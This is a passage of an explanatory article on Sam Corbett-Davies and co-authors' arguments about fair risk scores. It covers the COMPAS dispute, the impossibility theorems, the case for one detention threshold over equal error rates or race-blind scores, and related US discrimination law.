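# Sam Corbett-Davies on fair algorithmic decisions: accurate risk estimates, one threshold, and attention to consequences

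## Risk scores, the COMPAS dispute and the impossibility results

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how to use statistical predictions in decisions about people without treating some groups unjustly. Courts use such predictions to decide whom to hold before trial, and banks use them to decide whom to lend to. In a series of papers, mostly with Sharad Goel, the computer scientist Sam Corbett-Davies has argued that a fair algorithm should estimate each person's risk as accurately as it can, that decision makers should treat equally risky people alike, and that the system should be judged by how its decisions affect people. He and his co-authors reject rules that require equal error rates, or equal detention or approval rates, across racial and other groups.

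Corbett-Davies was a doctoral student at Stanford when the first piece appeared in 2016, and he was still affiliated with Stanford on the two papers that made the argument formal. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) worked out the best rule for detaining defendants with and without fairness constraints. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) extended the criticism to the main definitions of fairness in machine learning. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) rewrote that paper under the same title, arguing much more openly from consequences. By March 2021, Corbett-Davies had moved to Facebook, which listed him as a research science manager (Facebook, 2021).

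### The COMPAS dispute

The argument grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts across the United States use when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. It scores each defendant's likelihood of reoffending from 1 to 10, based on more than 100 factors that include age, sex and criminal history but not race. In May 2016 *Machine Bias*, an investigation by the American news organisation ProPublica, reported that the tool made mistakes about equally often for Black and white defendants, but that the kinds of mistakes it made were very different for the two groups.

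For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica obtained the scores of everyone whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014 and matched them to court records. The reporters counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, excluding traffic tickets and missed court dates, and treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction of higher risk. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 805 of 1,795 Black defendants (45%) had such a score, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23%). Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely to have low scores (48%, compared with 28% of Black defendants).

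Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, rejected the charge of racial bias in its *Response to ProPublica*. It argued that a score meant the same thing whoever received it. ProPublica's own counts largely support this. Among defendants with higher scores, 63% of Black and 59% of white defendants reoffended.

In a 2016 Washington Post article, *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson, Avi Feller and Goel explained how both sides could have their facts right. In their sample of about 5,000 Broward defendants, 60% of white and 61% of Black defendants with a score of seven reoffended, and the rates were also roughly equal at every other score. Yet among those who did not reoffend, 42% of Black defendants and 22% of white defendants had a medium or high score. Both findings could hold because the groups' overall reoffending rates differed,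 at 52% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If scores mean the same for both groups and one group reoffends more often, they argued, then more of that group will score high, and so will more of its members who never reoffend.

They still had concerns about COMPAS. They thought the burden on Black defendants created a duty to look for other policies, such as replacing money bail with electronic monitoring, although they also thought that letting the same score mean different risks for Black and white defendants would violate "the fundamental tenet of equal treatment". COMPAS might also be biased in ways they could not detect from the data, because Northpointe kept its formula secret and police may arrest Black people more often than white people for the same offence.

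Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that a processing error in the Broward data had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error also distorts the predictive values, but it barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's central finding still holds.

### A worked example

Suppose a court must decide whom to detain from two groups of 100 defendants. In group A, 50 people have a 10% risk of reoffending and 50 have a 40% risk. In group B, 80 have a 10% risk and 20 have a 40% risk. The court detains everyone whose risk is above 25%, a threshold that depends on how it weighs time in jail against crime prevented.

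Each percentage is a person's *true risk*, the probability that the person would reoffend given everything the decision maker can observe. Corbett-Davies and Goel write this as r(x) = Pr(Y = 1 | X = x), where X is the observable facts and Y is 1 if the person would reoffend. A *risk score* is an algorithm's estimate of true risk. Here the scores equal the true risks, so none of the results that follow are due to estimation error.

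| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend (base rate) | 25 of 100 (25%) | 16 of 100 (16%) |
| Detained | 50 of 100 (50%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Would reoffend, among the detained | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Detained, among those who would not reoffend (false positive rate) | 30 of 75 (40%) | 12 of 84 (about 14%) |
| Released, among those who would reoffend (false negative rate) | 5 of 25 (20%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |

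The *base rate* is the share of a group that would reoffend. The scores satisfy *calibration*, meaning that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in both groups. For example, 40% of people with a 40% score reoffend in group A, and the same is true in group B. The rule fails *demographic parity*, which would require the court to detain the same share of each group. Both error rates also differ between the groups. Someone who would not have reoffended is 2.8 times as likely to be detained in group A as in group B.

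This example illustrates the Washington Post argument. Because there are only two levels of risk, group A's higher base rate means that it has more people at 40%. Six in ten people at that level would not reoffend, so the court wrongly detains 30 people from A and 12 from B. A also has fewer people who would not reoffend, 75 against 84, which widens the gap in false positive rates a little further.

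### Chouldechova's identity

Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, reduced the matter to a line of algebra. Let p be the base rate, FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) the share of flagged people who reoffend. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that in any group

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR}).$$

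This is just counting. The reoffenders whom the rule catches make up a fraction p(1 − FNR) of the group. For each of them, the flagged pool holds (1 − PPV)/PPV people who would not reoffend. Multiplying the two gives the share of the group that the rule flags wrongly, and dividing by 1 − p, the share that would not reoffend, gives the false positive rate. For the invented groups:

- Group A: (0.25/0.75) × (0.6/0.4) × 0.8 = 0.40
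- Group B: (0.16/0.84) × (0.6/0.4) × 0.5 ≈ 0.14

Suppose a reformer keeps PPV at 40% in both groups and makes B's false negative rate match A's 20%. B's false positive rate would rise to about 23%, still well short of A's 40%. When PPV and FNR are equal, the groups' false positive rates can differ only through the factor p/(1 − p), which differs whenever the base rates do. No rule can therefore equalise all three quantities across groups with unequal base rates, so long as some flags are right and some are wrong.

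ProPublica's counts also fit the identity, which splits the disparity in false positive rates into three factors. The odds of reoffending were 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants, which by itself would make the Black false positive rate 1.63 times the white one. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than white reoffenders (72% against 52%), which multiplies the ratio by 1.38. Its predictive value was slightly higher for Black defendants, which multiplies the ratio by 0.85. The product is about 1.9, the ratio of the Black false positive rate (45%) to the white one (23%).

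Chouldechova thought the disparity could be harmful even though it followed from arithmetic. She showed that if a high score brings a harsher penalty, the average penalty among people who do not reoffend differs between the groups by the extra penalty times the gap in false positive rates. According to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, she also reinterpreted the Broward scores so that they were wrong equally often for both races. The share of correct predictions then stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants, so a high score no longer meant the same thing for the two groups. Broward County told ProPublica that it had not changed how it used the scores.

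The reverse pattern also appears in COMPAS. *Algorithmic Fairness*, Downey's 2025 replication of the ProPublica and Washington Post analyses, makes the same comparison between men and women. The false positive rates are almost identical (32.4% for men and 32.1% for women), and the false negative rates are close (37.1% and 39.2%). But men reoffend more often (47% against 36%), so the predictive values must differ: 64% of flagged men faced a new charge, compared with 51% of flagged women. COMPAS is therefore fair between the sexes by ProPublica's standard but unfair to women by Northpointe's.

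In the 2016 version of her paper, Chouldechova treated calibration at every score as a guarantee of equal predictive values above a cutoff. She withdrew this claim in the 2017 revision, because the groups can be distributed differently across the scores above the cutoff. A calibrated score can therefore produce equal error rates at a cutoff even when base rates differ. For example, two groups with base rates of 50% and 20% can both have false positive and false negative rates of 20% if 80% of the flagged people in the first group would reoffend and 50% in the second. A score that assigns those flagged people risks of 80% and 50% can still be calibrated. The Washington Post's flat statement that a score cannot be fair in both ways is therefore correct for a score with two categories, like the "low" and "medium or high" of its own chart, but too strong for a score with more categories.

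### The theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan

A second result closes that gap by dropping the cutoff and looking at the scores themselves. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions:

1. Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who receive a score of v, a fraction v would reoffend. (This asks a little more than calibration as defined earlier, since the score must also equal the actual frequency.)
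2. Balance for the negative class: people who would not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
3. Balance for the positive class: people who would reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

The theorem is that a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the available facts allow perfect prediction, with every true risk either 0 or 1.

The invented groups fail both balance conditions. In A, 75 people would not reoffend. Of these, 45 have a score of 0.1 and 30 have a score of 0.4, so their average is 0.22. In B, 84 people would not reoffend. Of these, 72 have a score of 0.1 and 12 have a score of 0.4, so their average is about 0.14. People who would reoffend average 0.34 in A and 0.25 in B.

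The proof shows why no cleverer score could do better. Let x be the average score of people who would not reoffend and y the average of those who would. Calibration makes the scores in a group add up to the number of its members who would reoffend, which gives one equation per group:

- Group A: 75x + 25y = 25, or y = 1 − 3x
- Group B: 84x + 16y = 16, or y = 1 − 5.25x

Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. The two lines cross only at x = 0 and y = 1, where prediction is perfect because everyone who would reoffend scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. If the base rates were equal, the two lines would coincide, and a score could satisfy all three conditions, for example by giving everyone the base rate.

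Equal base rates make balance possible but don't guarantee it. A third group of 100 people, all at 25% risk, would have the same base rate as A. But under accurate scores, its members who would not reoffend would have an average score of 0.25, compared with 0.22 for those in A.

Kleinberg and his co-authors also proved an approximate version of the theorem, in which a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if base rates are close to equal or prediction is close to perfect. The theorem applies to a judge's private estimates as well as a computer's, whether or not those estimates take group membership into account.

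*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) generalises the result. It proves that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify fairness, and it also recovers the Kleinberg theorem. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops the assumption that people behave the same way whatever rule they face. If people respond to the rule, a designer can achieve both equal error rates and equal predictive values, even where the groups differ in their costs and in how informative the evidence about them is. Chouldechova's identity still applies, so an imperfect rule can do this only by equalising the groups' base rates. A policy that changes incentives over years may be able to do that, but a court deciding about a fixed set of defendants cannot.

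Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan declined to recommend which condition to give up. Corbett-Davies and Goel took the theorems mainly as proof that several flawed criteria conflict with one another, and argued for a single risk threshold instead.

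## The argument for a single threshold

The argument starts with a score for detention policies that Corbett-Davies and colleagues defined in 2017. The score weighs the violent crimes a policy prevents against the number of people it detains. A constant, c, sets how many prevented violent crimes justify one detention. If c is 0.25, society would accept four detentions to prevent one violent crime.

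### From costs and benefits to a threshold

A decision rule d gives a defendant with observable facts x a probability of detention, d(x). Y has the same meaning as before, except that only violent crime counts. The *immediate utility* of the rule is

$$u(d,c) = E[Y\,d(X)] - c\,E[d(X)].$$

The first term is the number of violent crimes prevented per defendant. The second is the share of defendants detained, priced at c. A court cannot see Y, but among people with the same observable facts Y averages out to their true risk, r(x). Substituting r for Y gives

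$$u(d,c) = E[d(X)\,(r(X) - c)].$$

Each defendant now contributes separately to the total. Detaining someone adds r(x) − c, and releasing them adds nothing. Detention therefore raises the total when risk is above c and lowers it when risk is below c, so the best policy is a *threshold rule* that detains only those whose risk exceeds c. Under this rule, race matters only if it changes the estimate of risk.

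In the invented example of groups A and B, with c at 0.25, detaining a person with a 40% risk has a net benefit equal to preventing 0.15 crimes, and detaining a person with a 10% risk has a net loss of the same size. The threshold rule detains 50 people from A and 20 from B, all with a 40% risk, for a total net benefit equal to preventing 7.5 + 3 = 10.5 crimes.

In 2018 Corbett-Davies and Goel reached the same rule from a fuller set of payoffs, with a separate value for each kind of correct decision and a separate cost for each kind of error. For detention before trial most of these terms cancel, which leaves

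$$t = \frac{\text{cost of detaining a person}}{\text{benefit of preventing a crime}}.$$

If preventing a crime does twice as much good as a detention does harm, the court should detain people with at least a 50% risk. This ratio of harm to benefit, here one half, is c in the 2017 paper. In 2023 Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues applied the same method to diabetes screening. If early treatment is worth 50 times the cost of a blood test, doctors should test everyone with at least a 2% chance of having the disease.

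### The premises

The derivation is short because it assumes a good deal:

- Costs and benefits are the same for everyone. Every violent crime does equal harm, and every detention costs c, whoever the defendant is.
- The scores equal true risk.
- Decisions do not affect one another, and no quota binds. The value of detaining one person does not depend on what happens to the next, and the decision maker can take the better action for everyone.
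- The decision maker is risk neutral, and so cares only about expected costs and benefits, not about how uncertain they are.
- Only immediate effects count. The word "immediate" in the name of the utility function marks the exclusion of long-term and systemic effects.

Some of these assumptions are easier to relax than others. If costs and benefits vary, the same algebra gives each person their own threshold. A cap on the total number of detentions does not by itself rule out a single threshold. The 2017 paper includes a proof that each value of c corresponds to exactly one detention rate, so a court with room for 30% of defendants can adjust its threshold until it detains 30%. Corbett-Davies and Goel raised a different concern about caps in 2018. When a benefit is scarce, policymakers may want to give some groups priority.

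Immediate utility also has no term for equality between groups, so it omits a harm that matters to anyone who thinks a gap in detention rates is bad in itself. The formula can therefore be used to calculate how much a fairness constraint reduces immediate utility, but not to show that the reduction is too large.

### The 2017 theorem

Suppose a legislature imposes a fairness constraint anyway. Many rules will satisfy it, and the legislature presumably wants the one with the highest utility, which the main theorem of the 2017 paper describes. Under either demographic parity or equal false positive rates, the best rule detains everyone above a threshold that differs from group to group, although the two constraints produce different thresholds. With no constraint, the best rule has one threshold for everybody.

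Earlier researchers had proposed group-specific thresholds to reach parity. The theorem shows that no other method does so with a smaller loss of net benefit, so a court that wants parity with the least loss must hold different races to different standards of risk.

The proof for demographic parity takes a few lines. If the court must detain the same share of every group, it does best to take the riskiest people in each. The risk at which "the riskiest 30%" begins is higher in a group with more high-risk people, so the cutoffs differ. In the invented example, equal detention rates would force the court to release 30 of A's people with a 40% risk, or to detain 30 of B's people with a 10% risk, or to do some of each. Every option lowers the total from 10.5 to 6. (With only two levels of risk, the court might have to choose among equally risky people by lottery. The theorem avoids this by assuming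 that risks are spread continuously between 0 and 1.)

Equal false positive rates require a subtler argument. Suppose a rule meets the constraint but, within some group, detains lower-risk people while releasing higher-risk ones. If it detains ten people with a 10% risk, nine of them would not have offended. The court could release those ten and instead detain fifteen people with a 40% risk, nine of whom would not have offended either. The group's false positive rate stays the same, so the constraint still holds. The court now prevents six crimes instead of one but detains five more people, so utility rises by 5 − 5c, which is positive because c is less than 1. Any rule that is not a threshold rule within each group can be improved by such a swap, so the best rule must apply a threshold within each group.

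The result also holds if the legislature requires only that false positive rates be within a fixed margin of each other. The groups could still share a threshold, but only if their distributions of risk happened to produce false positive rates that met the requirement. Equal base rates do not guarantee this, because one group can have more people at both extremes of risk and still have the same average. The conflict can therefore arise even when base rates are equal, whereas the theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan applies only when they differ.

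### The price in Broward County

To estimate how large the loss might be in practice, Corbett-Davies and colleagues used ProPublica's data from Broward County. They kept 3,377 Black and white defendants and recorded whether police arrested each of them for a violent crime within two years. They then built their own risk model, using logistic regression on age, sex, prior convictions and the COMPAS violence score, and added a step to convert its output into probabilities. They left out race and found that adding it did not improve the predictions. The model ranked a defendant who reoffended above one who did not 75% of the time, compared with 73% for COMPAS.

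Every policy in the comparison detained 30% of defendants, roughly the share who scored 5 or more on COMPAS. For each constraint, the researchers looked for the thresholds that prevented the most violent crime, fitting the model on 70% of the data and measuring the results on the rest. They averaged the results over 100 random splits. Besides the two constraints already described, they tested a milder one that requires equal detention rates only among defendants with a similar number of prior convictions.

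| Constraint | Share of detainees who are low risk | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates, given prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

"Low risk" here means that the single-threshold rule would have released the person. Each policy detains 300 out of 1,000 defendants. Under demographic parity, about 51 of those 300 are low-risk people detained in place of 51 riskier people, who are released.

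A single threshold also does harm, according to the same paper. It detains 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants not later arrested for a violent crime, it detains 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. The authors suggested keeping one threshold but reducing the harm by collecting better data, raising the threshold for everyone, or replacing jail with supervision in the community so that mistakes are less damaging.

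These estimates are rough. The percentages are averages from one county, given without margins of error, and they count arrests, not crimes. The sample also seems likely to overstate violent reoffending, because it includes everyone arrested for violence within two years but includes other people only if they spent two full years out of custody. Barenstein found that a similar imbalance inflated the reoffending rate in ProPublica's files. The direction of the result is more certain than its size, because the theorem already implies that a constraint cannot improve on the best unconstrained rule.

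### The 25% illustration

Corbett-Davies and Goel used the Broward data again in 2018 to argue that parity can hurt both groups. They supposed that the right threshold was 25%. As printed, their paper gives thresholds of 17% for Black defendants and 31% for white defendants as the way to equalise false positive rates with the least loss, and 16% and 31% for demographic parity. But they then write that white defendants face too strict a standard and that Black communities suffer from too lenient a standard.

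The numbers and the text cannot both be right, because a lower threshold means the court detains people at lower risk. The labels on the numbers are almost certainly swapped. Under a single threshold, the false positive rate is higher for Black defendants, so equalising the rates means detaining fewer Black defendants or more white ones. That requires a higher threshold for Black defendants (31%) than for white defendants (17%). The 2017 paper's example of race-specific thresholds also has the higher one for Black defendants.

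The argument makes sense once the labels are corrected. White defendants with risks between 17% and 25% go to jail even though, given the assumed costs, detaining them does more harm than good. Black defendants with risks between 25% and 31% go free even though detaining them would do more good than harm. Corbett-Davies and his coauthors argued that this also hurts Black communities if the victims of the resulting crimes are mostly Black.

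### Greatest benefit and equal treatment

Two different reasons support the single threshold, and the papers often present them together. It produces the greatest total benefit, and it holds everyone to the same standard. With race-specific thresholds, as the 2017 paper points out, a court may release a Black defendant and detain a white defendant who is equally risky.

A single threshold treats equally risky people alike, but it does not always produce the greatest benefit. A court that detained everyone with a risk above 5% would detain far too many people if c were 0.25. And if jailing a single parent does more harm than jailing someone without children, the greatest benefit requires two thresholds, so two equally risky people will be treated differently. Corbett-Davies and Goel accepted this in 2018, using the same example, and said that society might reasonably set different thresholds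 for different groups. They treated the single threshold as their usual starting point, which consequences could override.

A single threshold can also give a false appearance of equal treatment. The 2017 paper describes a malicious official who wants to release every white defendant. In each race, 20% of defendants would reoffend, and the official detains anyone with a score above 30%. He scores Black defendants carefully, as 10%, 20% or 40% risks, but ignores everything he knows about white defendants and gives each of them a score of 20%. The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, but he detains only Black defendants. A single threshold therefore holds everyone to the same standard only if the scores make equally good use of what the court knows about each person. This means the same-standard argument depends on accurate scores just as much as the argument from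 total benefit does.

In 2017, Corbett-Davies and his colleagues said that the choice between safety and parity was hard and the best course unclear, and they offered equal treatment as a consideration in favour of the single threshold. By 2023, the case rested mainly on consequences, and Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues were asking anyone who preferred a rule about process to explain what the rule was for.

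### Does each community gain?

A policy can have the greatest total benefit and still sacrifice one group to another. Corbett-Davies and Goel responded to this concern in 2018 by noting that most violent crime is committed by someone the victim knows, and that there is evidence that most of it occurs within racial groups. The benefit of detaining a dangerous person therefore goes mostly to that person's own community, which also bears the cost. If so, the threshold that is best for society is also best for each community.

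The conclusion follows if each community's share of the costs of detaining its members equals its share of the benefits. If a community bears a fraction k of the cost and receives a fraction s of the benefit, its own best threshold is k/s times the social one. With a social threshold of 25%, a community that bears all the cost and gets 80% of the benefit would do best with a threshold of about 31%. In the 2018 illustration, equalizing false positive rates would also give Black defendants a threshold of about 31%, so on these assumptions it would suit the Black community better than the single threshold does. If outsiders paid half the cost, for example through county taxes, the community's best threshold would fall to about 16%.

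The paper's evidence is too imprecise to settle this. "Most" could mean 55% or 95%, and a victim who knows the attacker may still belong to another community. The claim is plausible as a rough approximation, but it cannot support the conclusion that parity harms Black defendants' communities when the thresholds are only six points apart.

A rule that benefits a community can also harm some of its members. At a risk of 30%, seven in ten of the people detained would not have committed a violent crime, and they lose their freedom for other people's safety. In diabetes screening, the patient who gives up a morning for the blood test is the one who benefits from early treatment. The 2023 paper uses screening as its main example for the single threshold, and in that case the rule that is best overall also gives each patient the best expected outcome. The argument is therefore much stronger in medicine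 than in bail.

### US discrimination law

American law has two main ideas of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. *Disparate impact* means an unjustified adverse effect on a protected group, whatever the motive. The leading disparate impact case is Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971). The company required a high school diploma for promotion, which shut out most of its Black employees and had little to do with how well people did the job. The Supreme Court held this unlawful without requiring proof of a racist motive. The disparity would have been legal if the job had really required a diploma.

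Corbett-Davies and Goel argued in 2018 that, given their premises, a threshold rule causes no unjustified disparate impact. Any other rule could be replaced by a threshold rule that detains fewer people and prevents as much crime, so achieving a legitimate goal requires accepting the disparities that remain. They read "unjustified" as an economist would. Their argument is also partly an analogy, since disparate impact law comes mainly from statutes on areas like employment and housing, and they cited no ruling that applies it to bail.

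Their point about race-specific thresholds has a firmer legal basis. The 2017 paper, co-written by the law professor Aziz Huq, says such thresholds would probably trigger strict scrutiny, the most demanding test under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. This matters for legislation such as a 2019 Idaho bill, which did not pass but would have required equal error rates from pretrial risk tools. By the 2017 theorem, the most efficient way to equalise false positive rates would have been to set a threshold for each race, which the courts might well have struck down.

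The same body of law also poses a problem for Corbett-Davies and his colleagues, because the most accurate scores may have to use race or sex. In their 2018 paper, they cited State v. Loomis (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a sex-specific risk tool at sentencing, reasoning that it made the estimates more accurate. But Loomis had objected only that the tool denied him due process, so the court did not decide whether it violated equal protection. They also cited race-conscious college admissions as proof that the law allows some use of protected traits for a good enough purpose. In SFFA v. Harvard (2023), the Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues acknowledged the change and described the remaining exceptions as few and far between.

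Federal policy has since moved against disparate impact claims too. In April 2025 President Trump's executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact liability. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations it funds. Neither step repealed the employment and housing statutes, which private plaintiffs can also enforce. The federal government now does much less to challenge unequal results than to challenge the use of protected traits. That favours a single threshold over race-specific ones, but it also makes including race or sex in the scores riskier, even where it would improve their accuracy.

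## The case against equal error rates and group-blind scores, and the replies

When a court applies one risk threshold to two groups, the groups' false positive rates usually differ. Corbett-Davies and his co-authors argue that this gap is poor evidence of unfairness and that forcing the rates to match does harm. They make a similar argument against *blinding*, which means leaving race, sex and other protected traits out of the risk model.

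### Inframarginality

Moving a threshold from 25% to 30% changes the outcome only for people whose risk lies between those figures. Whether a court holds everyone to the same standard therefore depends on how it treats people near the threshold. A group's false positive rate averages over all its members who would not reoffend, including many far from the threshold, so it depends on the group's whole distribution of risk. Economists call this the problem of *inframarginality* and had long known it from tests of whether human decision makers discriminate.

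In the invented example, the court's false positive rate is 40% in group A (30 of 75) and 14% in group B (12 of 84). Suppose police then arrest another 135 members of A for trivial offences, none of whom pose any risk, and the court releases them all. The court still wrongly detains 30 people from A, but now out of 210 who would not reoffend instead of 75, so A's rate falls to 14% and matches B's. The disparity disappears even though the police have harmed group A and the court has not changed how it makes decisions. In 2018, Corbett-Davies and Goel used a similar example about drug arrests to show that a group's false positive rate is a poor guide to its well-being.

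A court that wants equal rates among the original 200 people has two simple options. It can detain 24 more people from B, all at 10% risk, about 22 of whom would not reoffend. Or it can release about 32 people from A at 40% risk, about 13 of whom would reoffend. If preventing one crime justifies four detentions, as before, detaining the 24 cuts the net benefit from 10.5 crimes to 6.9, and releasing the 32 cuts it to 5.7. The option that preserves more of the benefit therefore reaches parity by detaining 24 more people from B, without releasing anyone from A.

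In 2023 Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues proved that for almost every set of risk distributions, the policy with the greatest benefit violates both demographic parity and equal false positive rates. "Almost every" is meant in the technical sense that exact equality is a coincidence, which the slightest change in one group's distribution would undo. The theorem does not show that the gaps are large. Under COMPAS, for example, men and women have nearly identical false positive rates.

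### Diabetes screening

The same paper applies the argument to medicine, using a national health survey of about 15,000 adults. Its risk model uses age, body mass index and race. About 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans in the data have diabetes. If doctors screen everyone with at least a 1.5% risk, they screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. Among people who do not have diabetes, they screen 79% and 67%, so the policy violates both demographic parity and equal false positive rates.

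To screen 75% of each group, doctors would have to raise the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lower it to 1% for white Americans. Some Asian Americans would then miss a worthwhile test, and some white Americans would take a test that isn't worthwhile for them.

Both groups lose only a little in this example. A threshold of 1.5% implies that early treatment is worth about 67 times the cost of a test. An Asian American with a risk just under 2.2% who misses the test therefore loses, on average, about half the cost of a test, and a white American with a 1% risk who takes it loses about a third of that cost. The example is good evidence that parity can hurt both groups, though it does little to show that the harm is large.

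Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) support the broader claim with a separate study of heart disease, *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*. They built models of the ten-year risk that doctors use when prescribing statins, which lower cholesterol. They trained some models with a penalty for unequal error rates or unequal accuracy, and others to do as well as possible for the worst-served group. These methods typically brought no more net benefit to any group than ordinary training followed by a well-chosen threshold. The result assumes that the data measure disease equally well in every group and that there is no limit on how many people can have the drug.

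### Leaving race or sex out of the score

Asian patients have diabetes more often than white patients of the same age and BMI. A model that omits race averages over this difference, so it underestimates the risk of Asian patients and overestimates that of white patients. According to Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, a doctor who applies the 1.5% threshold to race-blind scores in effect applies a 3% threshold to Asian patients and a 1% threshold to white patients. Using race-blind scores thus subjects Asian patients to a higher risk threshold than demographic parity would.

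The Broward data show a similar pattern for sex. Among defendants with a COMPAS score of seven, about 55% of women and 65% of men reoffended, though the 2018 paper put the figures below 50% and above 60%. Women with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five. Both papers describe COMPAS as blind to sex. Published accounts of its inputs disagree about this, but the scores clearly do not correct for the difference. A court that took sex into account could detain fewer people, especially women, while preventing as much crime.

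Blinding does no such harm if the trait adds nothing to the prediction. But in that case, as Corbett-Davies and Goel pointed out, a designer could in theory train the model on white men alone, because whatever it learned would hold for everyone. The demand for blinding therefore conflicts with the demand for representative data, which matter most when groups differ in ways that affect the prediction.

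Some researchers want to go further than blinding and require *counterfactual fairness*, which means that a decision would have been the same if the person had belonged to another race, with everything that race affects, such as schooling and test scores, changing too. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues proved that in a simple model of college admissions, this forces the college to give every applicant the same chance of admission. The applicant with the best chance must have a chance equal to the average for all the people she might have been in another race. None of them can have a better chance than hers, so they must all have the same one. If she might have had any test score in that other race, this covers everyone in it. The same argument, starting from an applicant of that race, covers everyone in hers.

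The authors did not conclude that every model should include race. They worried that race-specific medical scores could encourage false beliefs about inherent differences, and that sex-specific scores could reduce trust in the courts. They accepted that the benefits of blinding can outweigh its drawbacks, which are not always as large as people might expect. They objected to treating blinding as a requirement of fairness regardless of its effects.

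### Why calibration is not enough

Blind scores can mean different things for different groups, and a calibration check would detect this. Corbett-Davies and his co-authors recommend the check, but passing it doesn't show that scores are fair. The malicious official who scored every white defendant at 20% would pass, and so could a bank that wanted to discriminate. Suppose Black and white applicants from the same ZIP code default equally often, but Black applicants tend to live in ZIP codes with high default rates. The bank scores people by ZIP code alone, ignoring their income and credit history. Applicants with the same score default equally often whatever their race, yet the bank can use the scores to refuse nearly every Black applicant, including many who would qualify on their full records. This resembles *redlining*, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods.

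Carelessness can have the same effect. In the diabetes data, the researchers simulated poor measurement of age and BMI for Asian patients. The noisy scores were still calibrated, but they bunched around the group average, which is well above the 1.5% threshold, so the share of Asian patients above it rose from 81% to 97%.

Coarse categories can hide discrimination too. A designer can set the cutoff for "high risk" at different points for two groups so that people labeled high risk reoffend at the same rate in both. The categories then look calibrated, but a court that detains everyone labeled high risk applies a lower risk threshold to one group. Yet a few broad categories with the same cutoffs for everyone will often fail a calibration test.

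Philosophers disagree about whether fairness requires calibration. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on algorithmic fairness, Brian Hedden reviewed eleven statistical criteria in 2021 and concluded that only calibration within groups is necessary, because without it the same score would be different evidence for different people. Hu replied in 2025 that a score calibrated for men and women, or for Black and white people, cannot be calibrated for every group that people belong to unless it is perfectly accurate. This is a problem for anyone who says that a score means the same thing for everybody, but less of one for Corbett-Davies and his co-authors, who value calibration mainly as a check on accuracy. It also shows that people are "equally risky" only given the facts someone chose to use.

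Castro, in *Just Machines*, argues that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. If police arrest Black people more often for the same offences, a score that corrected for this would look miscalibrated against arrest records but would be fairer. Robert Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, avoids this objection by asking for calibration to the outcome that matters, in this case crime rather than arrest. Long also thinks Corbett-Davies and Goel dismiss formal criteria too broadly, because calibration to the right outcome, combined with suitable thresholds, helps prevent unfairness.

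### Do the impossibility results matter?

Corbett-Davies and Goel saw the impossibility results mainly as conflicts between "various problematic fairness criteria", and denied that the results set a deeper limit on how fair an algorithm can be. Many other researchers took the results to mean that society must sacrifice one kind of fairness to get another.

They are right about what the theorems prove. A conflict between two statistics is a conflict between two values only if both statistics measure something valuable. Green and Hu, who criticise the statistical approach from a different direction, made a similar point in 2018 when they wrote that calling such a conflict an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia entry).

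But the theorems cannot show that equal error rates are worthless, and inframarginality does not quite show it either. It shows that a gap in error rates can arise without a double standard, but someone may still object that innocent members of one group go to jail more often. The conflict disappears in the 2017 framework only because immediate utility leaves out equality between groups. Adding a term for equality brings the conflict back as a trade-off between public safety and a more even spread of mistakes, much as Corbett-Davies and his colleagues described the choice in 2017. Their later reading is correct only if they have a separate moral argument against parity, so it matters how well they and their allies can answer parity's defenders.

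### The incentive to collect better data

Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro, who proposed a well-known method for equalising error rates in 2016, argued that requiring equal rates gives designers a reason to collect better data. If a tool makes more false positives in one group because it has less information about that group, the designer has to gather more to equalise the rates.

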